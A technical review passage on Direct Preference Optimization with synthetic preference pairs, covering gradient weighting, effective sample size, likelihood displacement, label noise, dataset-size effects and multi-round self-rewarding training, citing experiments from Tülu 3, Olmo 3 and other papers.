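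The reward gap also widened in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, whereas AlignEZ's narrowed as the data grew. AlignEZ does not rank a pool of answers, so this experiment neither confirms nor explains AlignEZ's decline. It does show that the reward gap alone is a poor guide to a preference pair's usefulness, since the pairs with the widest gaps trained a worse model than pairs with moderate ones.

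## What do repeated or low-contrast pairs do to gradient training?

Repeated pairs soon add little to gradient training. Pairs of similar answers can make a model worse, because DPO may lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Random labelling errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it unless most labels are wrong. So if more self-generated data does harm, low contrast is a more likely cause than repetition.

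### The DPO gradient

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. For one pair, the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where the margin $m$ is the rise in the chosen answer's log-probability since training began, minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model doesn't change during training, so the chain rule gives

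$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

Each training step moves against this gradient. The difference in brackets sets the direction, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.12 at 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) and 0.02 at 40. A margin of 20 nats requires only small changes per token. If both answers have 200 tokens, the probability of each chosen token has to rise by about 5% and that of each rejected token has to fall by about the same amount.

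Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters in practice, because a simpler method without it could cause the language model to degenerate.

### Repeated pairs

The gradient for a dataset is an average over its pairs, so ten copies of a pair have ten times the influence of one. If a dataset contains ten copies each of 1,000 pairs, one pass through it is almost the same as ten passes through the 1,000 distinct pairs. Near-duplicates have a similar effect because their gradients are nearly identical. Extra passes can help if the model hasn't yet learned the pairs, but they add no new comparisons and make memorisation more likely.

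Repetition also biases the model towards common kinds of answer. Suppose the chosen answer compares time to a river in 90 pairs and to a glacier in 10. At the first step, the river pairs have 90% of the total weight. If they reach a margin of 20 nats while the glacier pairs are still at zero, the river pairs' share falls to 68%, and at 40 nats to 24%. The falling weight corrects some of the imbalance, but only after the model has shifted a long way towards the river comparison.

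This tilt depends on rivers appearing more often among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If they are equally common in both, the pushes towards and away from them largely cancel. That can easily happen with self-generated pairs, since one model writes both answers.

### Effective sample size

Similar pairs also make the average gradient less reliable than their number suggests. Suppose each pair's gradient is the one that unlimited, varied data would give, plus a deviation with variance $s^2$. If the deviations of any two pairs have the same correlation $r$, the variance of the average over $n$ pairs is

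$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big(n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2\big) = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

With independent pairs it would be $s^2/n$. The $n$ correlated pairs are therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones.

| Pairs | $r = 0.001$ | $r = 0.01$ | $r = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |
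| 100,000 | 990 | 99.9 | 10.0 |

At a correlation of only $r = 0.01$, 1,000 pairs count as about 91 independent pairs, and 10,000 count as about 99. The effective number stays below $1/r$, which is 100 here, however many pairs a developer adds.

The ceiling depends on all pairs being equally correlated with one another, which might be roughly true if one template or one judge's bias affects them all. If only pairs with the same prompt are correlated, new prompts keep raising the effective number. For example, with a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt, ten pairs for each of 100 prompts count as 182 independent pairs, and ten pairs for each of 1,000 prompts count as 1,818.

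The effective number in this formula never falls as $n$ grows, so redundancy alone is no reason to expect a larger dataset to do harm.

### How similar are real gradients?

$r$ covers only the deviations that two gradients share, so measured gradient similarity doesn't give it directly. Two gradients may also be similar because both favour better answers, which training requires.

The evidence on similarity is also mixed. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* that in large models the gradients of different answers to one prompt have low cosine similarity. But *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.94 between question-and-answer data generated from two unrelated sources, and at most 0.26 between questions and documents, even when both came from the same source.

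Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. *Synthetic Mixed Training* used sequences of 2,048 tokens, each long enough to hold dozens of short questions. If single examples had a similarity of 0.25, averages over 50 of them would have a similarity of 0.94.

Answer format seems to affect similarity between datasets more than subject does. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found high similarity between datasets with the same answer format, such as single letters, and almost none between datasets with different formats. This may affect DPO less, because subtracting the rejected answer's gradient removes much of what the two answers share, including format.

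Despite this weakness, gradients can measure diversity better than embeddings. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced G-Vendi in *Prismatic Synthesis*. It applies the Vendi score to gradients from a small model with half a billion parameters. They compared it with older measures by fine-tuning more than 300 models on synthetic data. For mathematics datasets of 100,000 samples, G-Vendi's rank correlation with results on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for average pairwise embedding distance.

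Jung and colleagues also built two mathematics datasets to test what the diversity measures capture. One used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and the other used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. The second dataset was more diverse when measured with embeddings, but the first was more diverse by G-Vendi. Models trained on 10,000 samples from the first scored 54.8, while those trained on 50,000 from the second scored 42.1. The many personas varied the stories around the problems more than the reasoning needed to solve them. These models learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

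### When the two answers are alike

If the chosen and rejected answers are similar, their gradients largely cancel. Pan and colleagues note that DPO has no learning signal in the extreme case where both answers come from the same distribution. Pairs that are similar but not identical can be more harmful, because they may push down the probability of both answers.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived the condition for this. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

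$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,(|g_w|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,(g_w \cdot g_l - |g_l|^2)$$

where $C$ is the step size multiplied by $\beta$ and the pair's weight. The chosen answer becomes less probable if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $|g_w|^2$. For that to happen, the rejected answer's gradient has to be longer than the chosen one's and point in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues report that it is often longer.

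Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1 and the rejected one has length 1.2. If they are perpendicular, the chosen log-probability rises by $1.00C$ and the rejected one falls by $1.44C$. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the chosen log-probability falls by $0.08C$ and the rejected one falls by $0.36C$. The margin still grows, so the loss goes down, but the margin grows only about a ninth as fast, so the pair keeps a high weight for longer. If these proportions held until the margin reached 20 nats, the chosen answer would be about 300 times less probable than at the start.

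Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that training on a single pair of one-word answers can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect they call likelihood displacement. They first fine-tuned models to respond to statements with agreement or disagreement, then ran DPO on one prompt. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

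As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose each word has a vector whose first number measures disagreement and whose second measures emphasis, with "No" at $(2, 0)$ and "Never" at $(3, 1)$. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-1, -1)$, which points away from disagreement. "Yes", at $(-2, 0)$, lies partly in that direction. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses, words outside the pair gain more probability the more closely their vectors align with this difference.

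The rise in the probability of "Yes" shows that DPO can change the probability of an answer that is absent from the data. A theorem by Pan and colleagues rules this out, but it doesn't hold for real networks, in which all answers share the same weights.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It adds up the model's internal vectors over each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and then calculates

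$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - |H_w|^2$$

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but takes much less computation than gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen answers gained probability in low-scoring sets, but lost more probability as the score rose. Edit distance and the similarity of the answers' final internal vectors did not predict displacement, so a filter based on ordinary text similarity could remove the wrong pairs.

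The main experiment trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model wrote itself. A judge preferred refusals. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on unseen requests were similar.

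Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. A small set of self-generated pairs therefore trained a better model than a larger set, but the added pairs had less contrast, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger set of equally distinct pairs would do harm.

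### Later findings on displacement

Later papers have confirmed the problem and refined the explanation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that after one gradient step on a pair, answers similar to the chosen one also became more probable, while unrelated answers hardly changed. It suggests that this spillover may contribute to displacement. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout, so a short test run could end before the problem appears.

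No remedy for displacement seems to have become standard. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes changing the loss, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, which Razin and colleagues think is often the case when DPO is used for general instruction following. The risk is greater when both answers in a pair are refusals that differ only in wording and the main alternative is to comply.

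### Wrong labels

If the worse answer is labeled as chosen, the first step for that pair goes in exactly the opposite direction. When a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, the average initial gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its correct length. The noise stays about the same, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many independent pairs. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% wrong labels and 25 times as many with 40%. In the AlignEZ data, about 40% of labels conflicted with a reward model's preferences. Random errors are therefore a reason to collect more pairs, provided the new ones aren't redundant.

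Mislabelled pairs also gain influence during training. Once the model has learned from the correct pairs, a mislabelled one may have a margin of −20 nats. Its weight is then 0.88, more than seven times that of a correctly labelled pair at +20. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also notes that DPO makes stronger updates for pairs with low margins. A correct pair that the model hasn't learned yet gets the same weight as a mislabelled pair with the same margin.

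If the same comparison appears many times with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels, the opposing pushes balance at a margin of

$$m = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 22 nats when 10% of the labels are wrong, 14 when 20% are wrong and 4 when 40% are wrong. The model still learns the right preference, but more copies don't strengthen it beyond this point. Many passes over distinct pairs are riskier, because a large model can memorise each wrong label separately.

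Systematic labeling errors don't average out as the dataset grows. If a judge always prefers longer answers, a model trained on more of its labels learns that bias more reliably. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, but this filter misses any error that the reward model shares with the original judge.

In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) worked on label accuracy in pairs made with contrasting prompts, a method close to AlignEZ's. They trained a separate generator to keep good and bad answers distinct while keeping the bad ones close to what the model would normally write. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with ordinary contrasting prompts raised a fine-tuned Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 20.6% to 29.5%, and pairs from the trained generator raised it to 35.0%. The generator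 changed both properties at once, so the extra gain can't be credited to label accuracy alone. The first gain still shows that DPO can benefit from pairs similar to AlignEZ's, although a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the contrasting instructions.

### Reward models and online reinforcement learning

A reward model trained on preference pairs has a loss of the same form, with its scores in place of the log-probability ratios, so duplicates, correlated pairs and wrong labels affect it in the same way. Both scores in a pair can also fall together, but this does no harm by itself because only their difference matters. In a language model, however, probabilities must sum to one, so when both answers become less probable, other answers become more probable.

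In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and a reward model or program scores them. Repeated prompts and correlated answers still reduce the effective sample size, and errors in the reward act like wrong labels. Lowering the probability of a bad answer can also lower that of a similar good one. But if probability moves to a harmful third answer, the model will start to produce it and receive a low score, a correction that a fixed set of pairs can't provide.

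Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested how synthetic samples interact in this kind of training. They built groups of problems with nearly the same average individual value, then measured the value of each group as a whole, which varied much more widely. With groups of 512 problems, selecting by group value gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an average benchmark score of 35.2, compared with 34.2 for selecting by individual value and 34.0 for selecting at random. The gain is small, but it supports the view that a sample's usefulness depends on what else is in the dataset.

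## Does a larger set of synthetic pairs train a better model?

More synthetic pairs usually train a better model if they come with new prompts. The gains shrink as pairs are added, though, and some abilities peak and then decline. Making more pairs from the same answers brings little or no benefit, and a well-chosen smaller dataset can beat a larger one. The experiments mostly use answers from models other than the one being trained, so they test AlignEZ's inference only indirectly.

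### New prompts or new pairs?

Tülu 3 (2024) compared these two ways of enlarging a dataset. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The answers were then paired as in the standard version of UltraFeedback. Results improved on several benchmarks as DPO training used more unique prompts. The final datasets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

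They also enlarged UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000 by forming more pairs from the existing answers. Training on the largest dataset gave about the same average score as training on the smallest. Scores on reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics and AlpacaEval fell slightly as the number of pairs grew.

Many of these extra pairs are redundant. If answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, the other three comparisons follow. The extra pairs also have worse chosen answers. In the six possible pairs for a prompt, the best answer is chosen three times, the second-best twice and the third-best once, so half of the chosen answers are not the best available. This probably matters, because the quality of the chosen answer had a large effect on the trained model in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

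New prompts don't always help either. The Tülu 3 developers had GPT-4o write prompts from the viewpoint of many different personas, then built preference pairs from them. The pairs for following precise instructions improved the model, but the pairs for mathematics and coding didn't improve the benchmarks they targeted and slightly lowered the average score.

The developers also tried 14 dataset mixtures, whose average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3. Adding the persona prompts for instruction following to the best mixture lowered its score from 62.3 to 62.0. Differences this small may be noise, since changing the random seed alone moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by up to 0.3 points in the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning.

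A developer can also keep the same prompts and have more models write the answers. When Curci and colleagues did this, the average gain from training rose from 0.79 to 1.45 points in one comparison. However, one instruction-following benchmark accounts for more than 90% of that increase. Adding models made little difference overall on the other six benchmarks.

### Comparing pairs with other pairs

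Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found a way to reuse pairs that did help, up to a point. They compare two preference pairs and label the one in which the chosen answer leads by more. If $m_s$ is the trained model's margin for this stronger pair and $m_w$ its margin for the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m_s - \beta m_w\big)$$

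Training treats $m_w$ as fixed, because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to prefer the rejected response in the weaker pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, $m_s = 20$ nats and $m_w = 10$ nats, the loss is 0.31. Ordinary DPO would give the stronger pair a loss of 0.13, so the model keeps learning from strong preferences for longer under the new loss.

UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs allow about two billion such comparisons. Chittepu and colleagues used two per pair by default and tested other multiples. Performance got worse beyond a certain multiple, which they attribute to overfitting. When the quality of the model's answers is the priority, they recommend four or eight comparisons per pair, which is fewer than one in 3,000 of the possible comparisons. But using eight comparisons per pair instead of one also means training on eight times as many examples, so the decline may come from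 the amount of training as well as from reusing the same pairs.

### A peak at around 100,000 pairs

*Olmo 3* reports the clearest case of a decline as the number of prompts and pairs grows together. The developers trained models on different numbers of the pairs written by a large and a small Qwen 3 model. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset had about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data didn't help or lowered the scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had not yet levelled off when the other two began to fall. Early experiments with pairs judged by a GPT model showed similar trends.

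The later pairs were not necessarily worse than the earlier ones, since the same two models wrote them all. *Olmo 3* instead attributes the decline to too much optimisation, and treats dataset size as a setting to tune alongside the learning rate. In a single pass over the data, more pairs mean more training steps. If the learning rate starts at $\eta$ and falls steadily to zero, $N$ pairs in batches of $B$ give $N/B$ steps, and the learning rates of all steps add up to about

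$$\frac{\eta N}{2B}$$

Doubling the number of pairs doubles this total, and halving the starting learning rate cancels the increase. A developer could therefore test the two explanations by training on 200,000 pairs at half the usual learning rate. If the decline disappeared, the cause was probably excess optimisation, whereas a remaining decline would more likely be due to the pairs themselves.

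Mathematics may have kept improving partly because the models' answers kept getting longer. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs wrote longer answers. *Olmo 3* notes that longer answers raise scores on AIME. The published results don't isolate this effect.

For the chat model, the developers removed conversational pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered the mathematics scores after DPO but made the answers shorter and, in the developers' view, more usable. It also produced a better model after the later stage of reinforcement learning. The dataset that gives the best scores right after DPO is therefore not always the best one for the finished model.

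The developers chose the dataset size by weighing many benchmarks against one another, and some of these still benefited from more data after two had peaked. The final datasets have 200,000 prompts for the reasoning model and about 260,000 for the chat model.

The type of pair mattered too. In one set of experiments, the developers combined 50,000 pairs from a general mixture with 50,000 from a single subject. When that subject was code, coding scores fell, much as the persona prompts had failed to help Tülu 3. A prompt about code doesn't guarantee that one answer solves the problem better than the other.

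Pairs from a second source were more useful. The development version of the chat model averaged 51.9 before DPO, 57.6 after training on the Qwen pairs, 57.4 after training on GPT-judged pairs, and 60.4 after training on both. About 70% of the improvement over the Qwen pairs alone came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The other eight benchmarks improved by about one point on average.

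### When one ability improves and another collapses

A model trained on a larger dataset can also learn the intended behavior too strongly. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep a correct answer when a user argued for a wrong one. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and followed each answer with three turns of persuasion. Some DPO pairs trained the model in how to reply, using a reply written by GPT-4o-mini as the chosen one and the model's original reply as the rejected one. Other pairs trained it to answer the question correctly afterwards.

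Tan and colleagues trained a model on between 20% and 100% of each of two datasets. "Resist" taught the model to reject misleading arguments, and "Holistic" also taught it to accept valid corrections. From the smallest subset to the full dataset, the number of questions rose from 236 to 1,122, while the number of pairs rose from 5,404 to 25,610 for Resist and from 10,234 to 48,332 for Holistic.

The table shows results on unseen questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge. "Misled" is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned after misleading arguments. "Corrected" is the share of initially wrong answers that it fixed after valid arguments.

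| Share of dataset used | Resist: misled | Resist: corrected | Holistic: misled | Holistic: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 72.1% | 92.3% | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| 40% | 24.2% | 50.2% | 80.0% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 11.5% | 27.6% | 74.0% | 91.5% |
| 80% | 9.5% | 21.0% | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Training on more of the Resist dataset always reduced the share of misled answers, which is the measure the dataset was built to improve, but with diminishing returns. The first 60% of the dataset reduced that share by 85 points, and the remaining 40% reduced it by another five. But the trained model also became much less likely to accept valid corrections. It had largely learned to stick to its first answer, right or wrong.

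A model that can tell good arguments from bad ones should have a high "corrected" rate and a low "misled" rate. The gap between the two was 2 points before training, 26 points after training on 40% of the Resist data, and 8 points after training on all of it. By this measure, training on the full dataset produced a worse model than training on 40% of it. The measure is rough because the two rates come from different questions. The pattern was even stronger on safety questions, where the gap fell from 51 points with 20% of the Resist data to less than one point with all of it.

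The Holistic dataset avoided this collapse. On MMLU-Pro, the gap rose from 12 to 17 points as the share of data grew from 20% to 60%, then stayed at about 16. Even with both kinds of example, the model remained easy to mislead on knowledge questions.

Nothing suggests that the later Resist pairs were worse than the earlier ones. The whole dataset was one-sided, so training on more of it made the model more one-sided. Adding pairs with systematic labelling errors reinforces those errors in the same way. A developer who measured only resistance to misleading arguments would have concluded that the largest dataset was the best.

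### Can a subset match the full dataset?

If most of the useful information is in a small share of the pairs, a developer could train on that share alone. Lee, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) with 16,500 mathematics problems. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who selected prompts from UltraFeedback.) The 32-billion-parameter version of a model called s1 wrote the chosen solutions, and the 3-billion-parameter version wrote the rejected ones.

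A judge model rated the solutions on five qualities, including whether they used the facts of the problem correctly, whether the arithmetic was right and whether each step followed from the one before. For each quality, Lee and colleagues picked the 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs whose two solutions had the largest difference in ratings. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on each selection.

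Training on only 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.0 points on easier mathematics problems, 2.3 points on harder ones, and 0.8 points on science and engineering questions. On the harder mathematics problems, the models trained on 5,000 pairs scored within 0.65 points of the full dataset's 60%, and in some settings 5,000 pairs did better than 16,500. Selecting pairs by how well each step followed from the last gave the most consistent results.

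The results show diminishing returns, but they do not show that the small sets worked because they were carefully selected, because the main comparison has no random sets of the same sizes. If any 5,000 pairs were enough for the model to learn most of what it could from this data, a random set would have done about as well as a selected one.

Selecting pairs this way also reduces only the amount of training. Lee and colleagues had to generate all 16,500 pairs before they could choose among them. The judge rated each of the 33,000 solutions five times, so it had to produce at least 165,000 outputs.

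### A smaller mixture that beat a larger one

*When Data is the Algorithm* compares whole datasets on eight models. It combines five public collections, of which the Tülu 3 mixture is the largest, into a smaller dataset called UltraMix. To build the first version, the paper keeps pairs if the prompt is clear and a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, then removes duplicates and pairs whose chosen answers have low rewards. This leaves 170,000 pairs. A second version adds 17,000 pairs on math and code, and a third adds 3,000 on factual questions and reasoning.

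The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks. The last column is the mean over all eight models.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 50.1 | 56.6 | 44.3 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | about 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 47.4 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 47.6 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
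| UltraMix, third version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 49.0 |

The final version of UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 mixture on all eight models despite having 30% fewer pairs. The first version beat it on only six, and its average lead was small. Size still seems to have mattered among the five original datasets, since the Tülu 3 mixture was the best of them for every model.

Cleaner labels could explain much of UltraMix's advantage. In four of the original collections, including the Tülu 3 mixture, the reward model's ranking matched the label for only 70–80% of pairs. If a quarter of the labels on the 271,000 Tülu 3 pairs were wrong, then by the earlier formula for random labelling errors, those pairs would contain about as much information as 68,000 correctly labelled ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a disagreement with the reward model isn't always an error, but it shows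 how a smaller dataset can contain more information.

The first 170,000 pairs in UltraMix raised the mean score by 3.3 points, and the next 20,000 raised it by another 1.4. Each added pair therefore appears to have raised the score about 3.5 times as much as an average pair in the first version. This seems to contradict diminishing returns, but the researchers chose the added pairs after seeing which benchmarks lagged, then tested the models on the same benchmarks, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

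The paper also reports that factual questions make up 33.4% of the second version and 38.7% of the third, an increase of about 11,000 pairs, although the third version supposedly adds only 3,000. The share of mathematics falls too far to be explained by adding 3,000 pairs. Either these percentages are wrong or the versions differ in other ways, so the improvement from the last 3,000 pairs is hard to interpret. The comparison between UltraMix and the Tülu 3 mixture doesn't depend on this breakdown.

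### Pairs with the model's own answers

Tülu 3 compared preference pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one answer always came from the 8-billion-parameter model being trained, using the same prompts for both. Including the model's own answers improved average performance. The comparison changed who wrote the answers but not the number of pairs, so it doesn't show whether a larger set helps.

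In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model wrote both solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron on the pairs. When they trained it to prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one, its average mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0%. But the score also rose when they reversed the pairs and trained it to prefer the incorrect solution.

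Small gains from self-generated data are hard to interpret because a model that improves after training on its own pairs may have learned from something other than the labels, such as the style of the reasoning. A test of dataset size should therefore include runs with random or reversed labels. If these runs improve as much as runs with the original labels when the dataset grows, the gain doesn't come from the preferences the labels express.

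Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is the closest evidence on purely self-generated pairs, but its larger sets also had less contrast. A DPO test of AlignEZ's claim is still missing, and it would therefore have to use the same selection rule as the data grows.

Such a test would also need to separate the effects of bad data from those of too much training, which may have caused the peak in *Olmo 3*. If a model got worse after DPO on many self-generated pairs, that alone would not show that the later pairs were worse than the earlier ones.

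## What happens when generation and training are repeated in rounds?

Repeating generation and training usually improves a model for three or four rounds, though the gains tend to shrink. The chosen and rejected answers in a pair can become more alike, because a model that has learned to avoid bad answers produces fewer that can serve as the rejected ones. It is less clear whether a model's answers also become less varied, and the few measurements disagree.

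### A source that changes

A model's weights stay fixed while it generates a single batch. When generation and training are repeated in rounds, each batch trains the model that writes the next one, so the model's range of outputs can narrow. That would cause a real fall in average pairwise distance.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer equally often, and their rewards are 4, 3 and 2. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind by its reward and rescales the results to add up to one. After $t$ rounds, the probability of kind $k$ is

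$$p_k^{(t)} = \frac{p_k^{(0)}\, r_k^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}\, r_j^{\,t}}$$

The table assumes, as before, that two answers are 0.2 apart if they are the same kind and 0.8 apart otherwise. The last column is the average difference in reward between two random answers.

| Rounds | Reward 4 | Reward 3 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | Average distance | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
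| 1 | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 3.22 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 55.2% | 31.0% | 13.8% | 3.41 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 22.9% | 4.5% | 3.68 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 90.6% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 3.90 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Quality rises while diversity and contrast fall. This is what training is meant to do if the rewards are right, but a mistake in how they score the third kind of answer becomes hard to correct, because after eight rounds that kind appears only about once in 280 answers.

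The same compounding happens in DPO if each round uses the latest model as its reference. The ideal model after one round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With fixed rewards, $T$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(Tr/\beta)$, which is the result of a single round with $\beta/T$. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore have the same target as one round at $\beta = 0.025$, and allow the model to move much further from its starting point than one round at $\beta = 0.1$ would.

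The narrowing is faster if the model's own confidence is the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model. The ideal update then raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, two rounds turn probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. In this calculation, the most common answer gains probability whether or not it is the best one.

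Narrowing is not inevitable, however. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) studies problems whose solutions are either correct or incorrect. In its theory, a model that imitates its own correct solutions ends up producing only one of them, because any early lead in probability grows. DPO instead evens out the probabilities of the correct solutions, but it does not specifically favour solutions that use different ideas.

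### Results after each round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized the multi-round approach in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. (This is not the Yuan group that studied the DPO gradient.) They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt, scored them itself, and was then trained with DPO on the best and worst.

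In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before DPO to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. After the second round, its grades agreed with human rankings 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7% before DPO. But its answers more than doubled in length, which the win rates do not adjust for, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The second round used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, so the steady gains do not mean that each pair was as useful as before. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

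Later experiments ran four rounds. Dong and colleagues compared self-rewarding with their own method, SynPO, and with a method that uses a reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared self-rewarding with a version that can take rejected answers from the initial model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Only rows from the same paper are comparable, because the two papers used different starting models and judges.

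| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding (Dong and colleagues) | 5.4% | 20.1% | 21.7% | 22.4% | 24.8% |
| Best and worst of five (Dong and colleagues) | 5.4% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| SynPO (Dong and colleagues) | 5.4% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| Self-rewarding (Wang and colleagues) | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
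| Self-rewarding with old rejected answers (Wang and colleagues) | 8.7% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |

Every method improved in every round by this measure, but most of the gain came in the first two or three. Scores on other benchmarks peaked earlier. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, SynPO's score rose to 32.5% in the third round and fell to 31.4% in the fourth.

SynPO accumulates pairs from round to round, so its later models were trained on more data as well as higher-quality chosen answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The method also relies on GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the 18,000 examples that teach it to improve answers. The same examples served as starting data for the self-rewarding baseline, which may explain that baseline's large first gain.

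Imitation did worse than DPO. When Wang and colleagues trained a model only to copy the answers it had rated highest, its win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% after two rounds, then fell to 6.6% after four. Training only on a model's top-rated answers seems to stop helping sooner than training that also uses rejected answers as examples of what to avoid.

### Shrinking contrast

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in each round of self-rewarding. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its initial size, and the internal representations of the two sets of answers became more similar. This happened because the improving model writes both, so the rejected answers improve along with the chosen ones.

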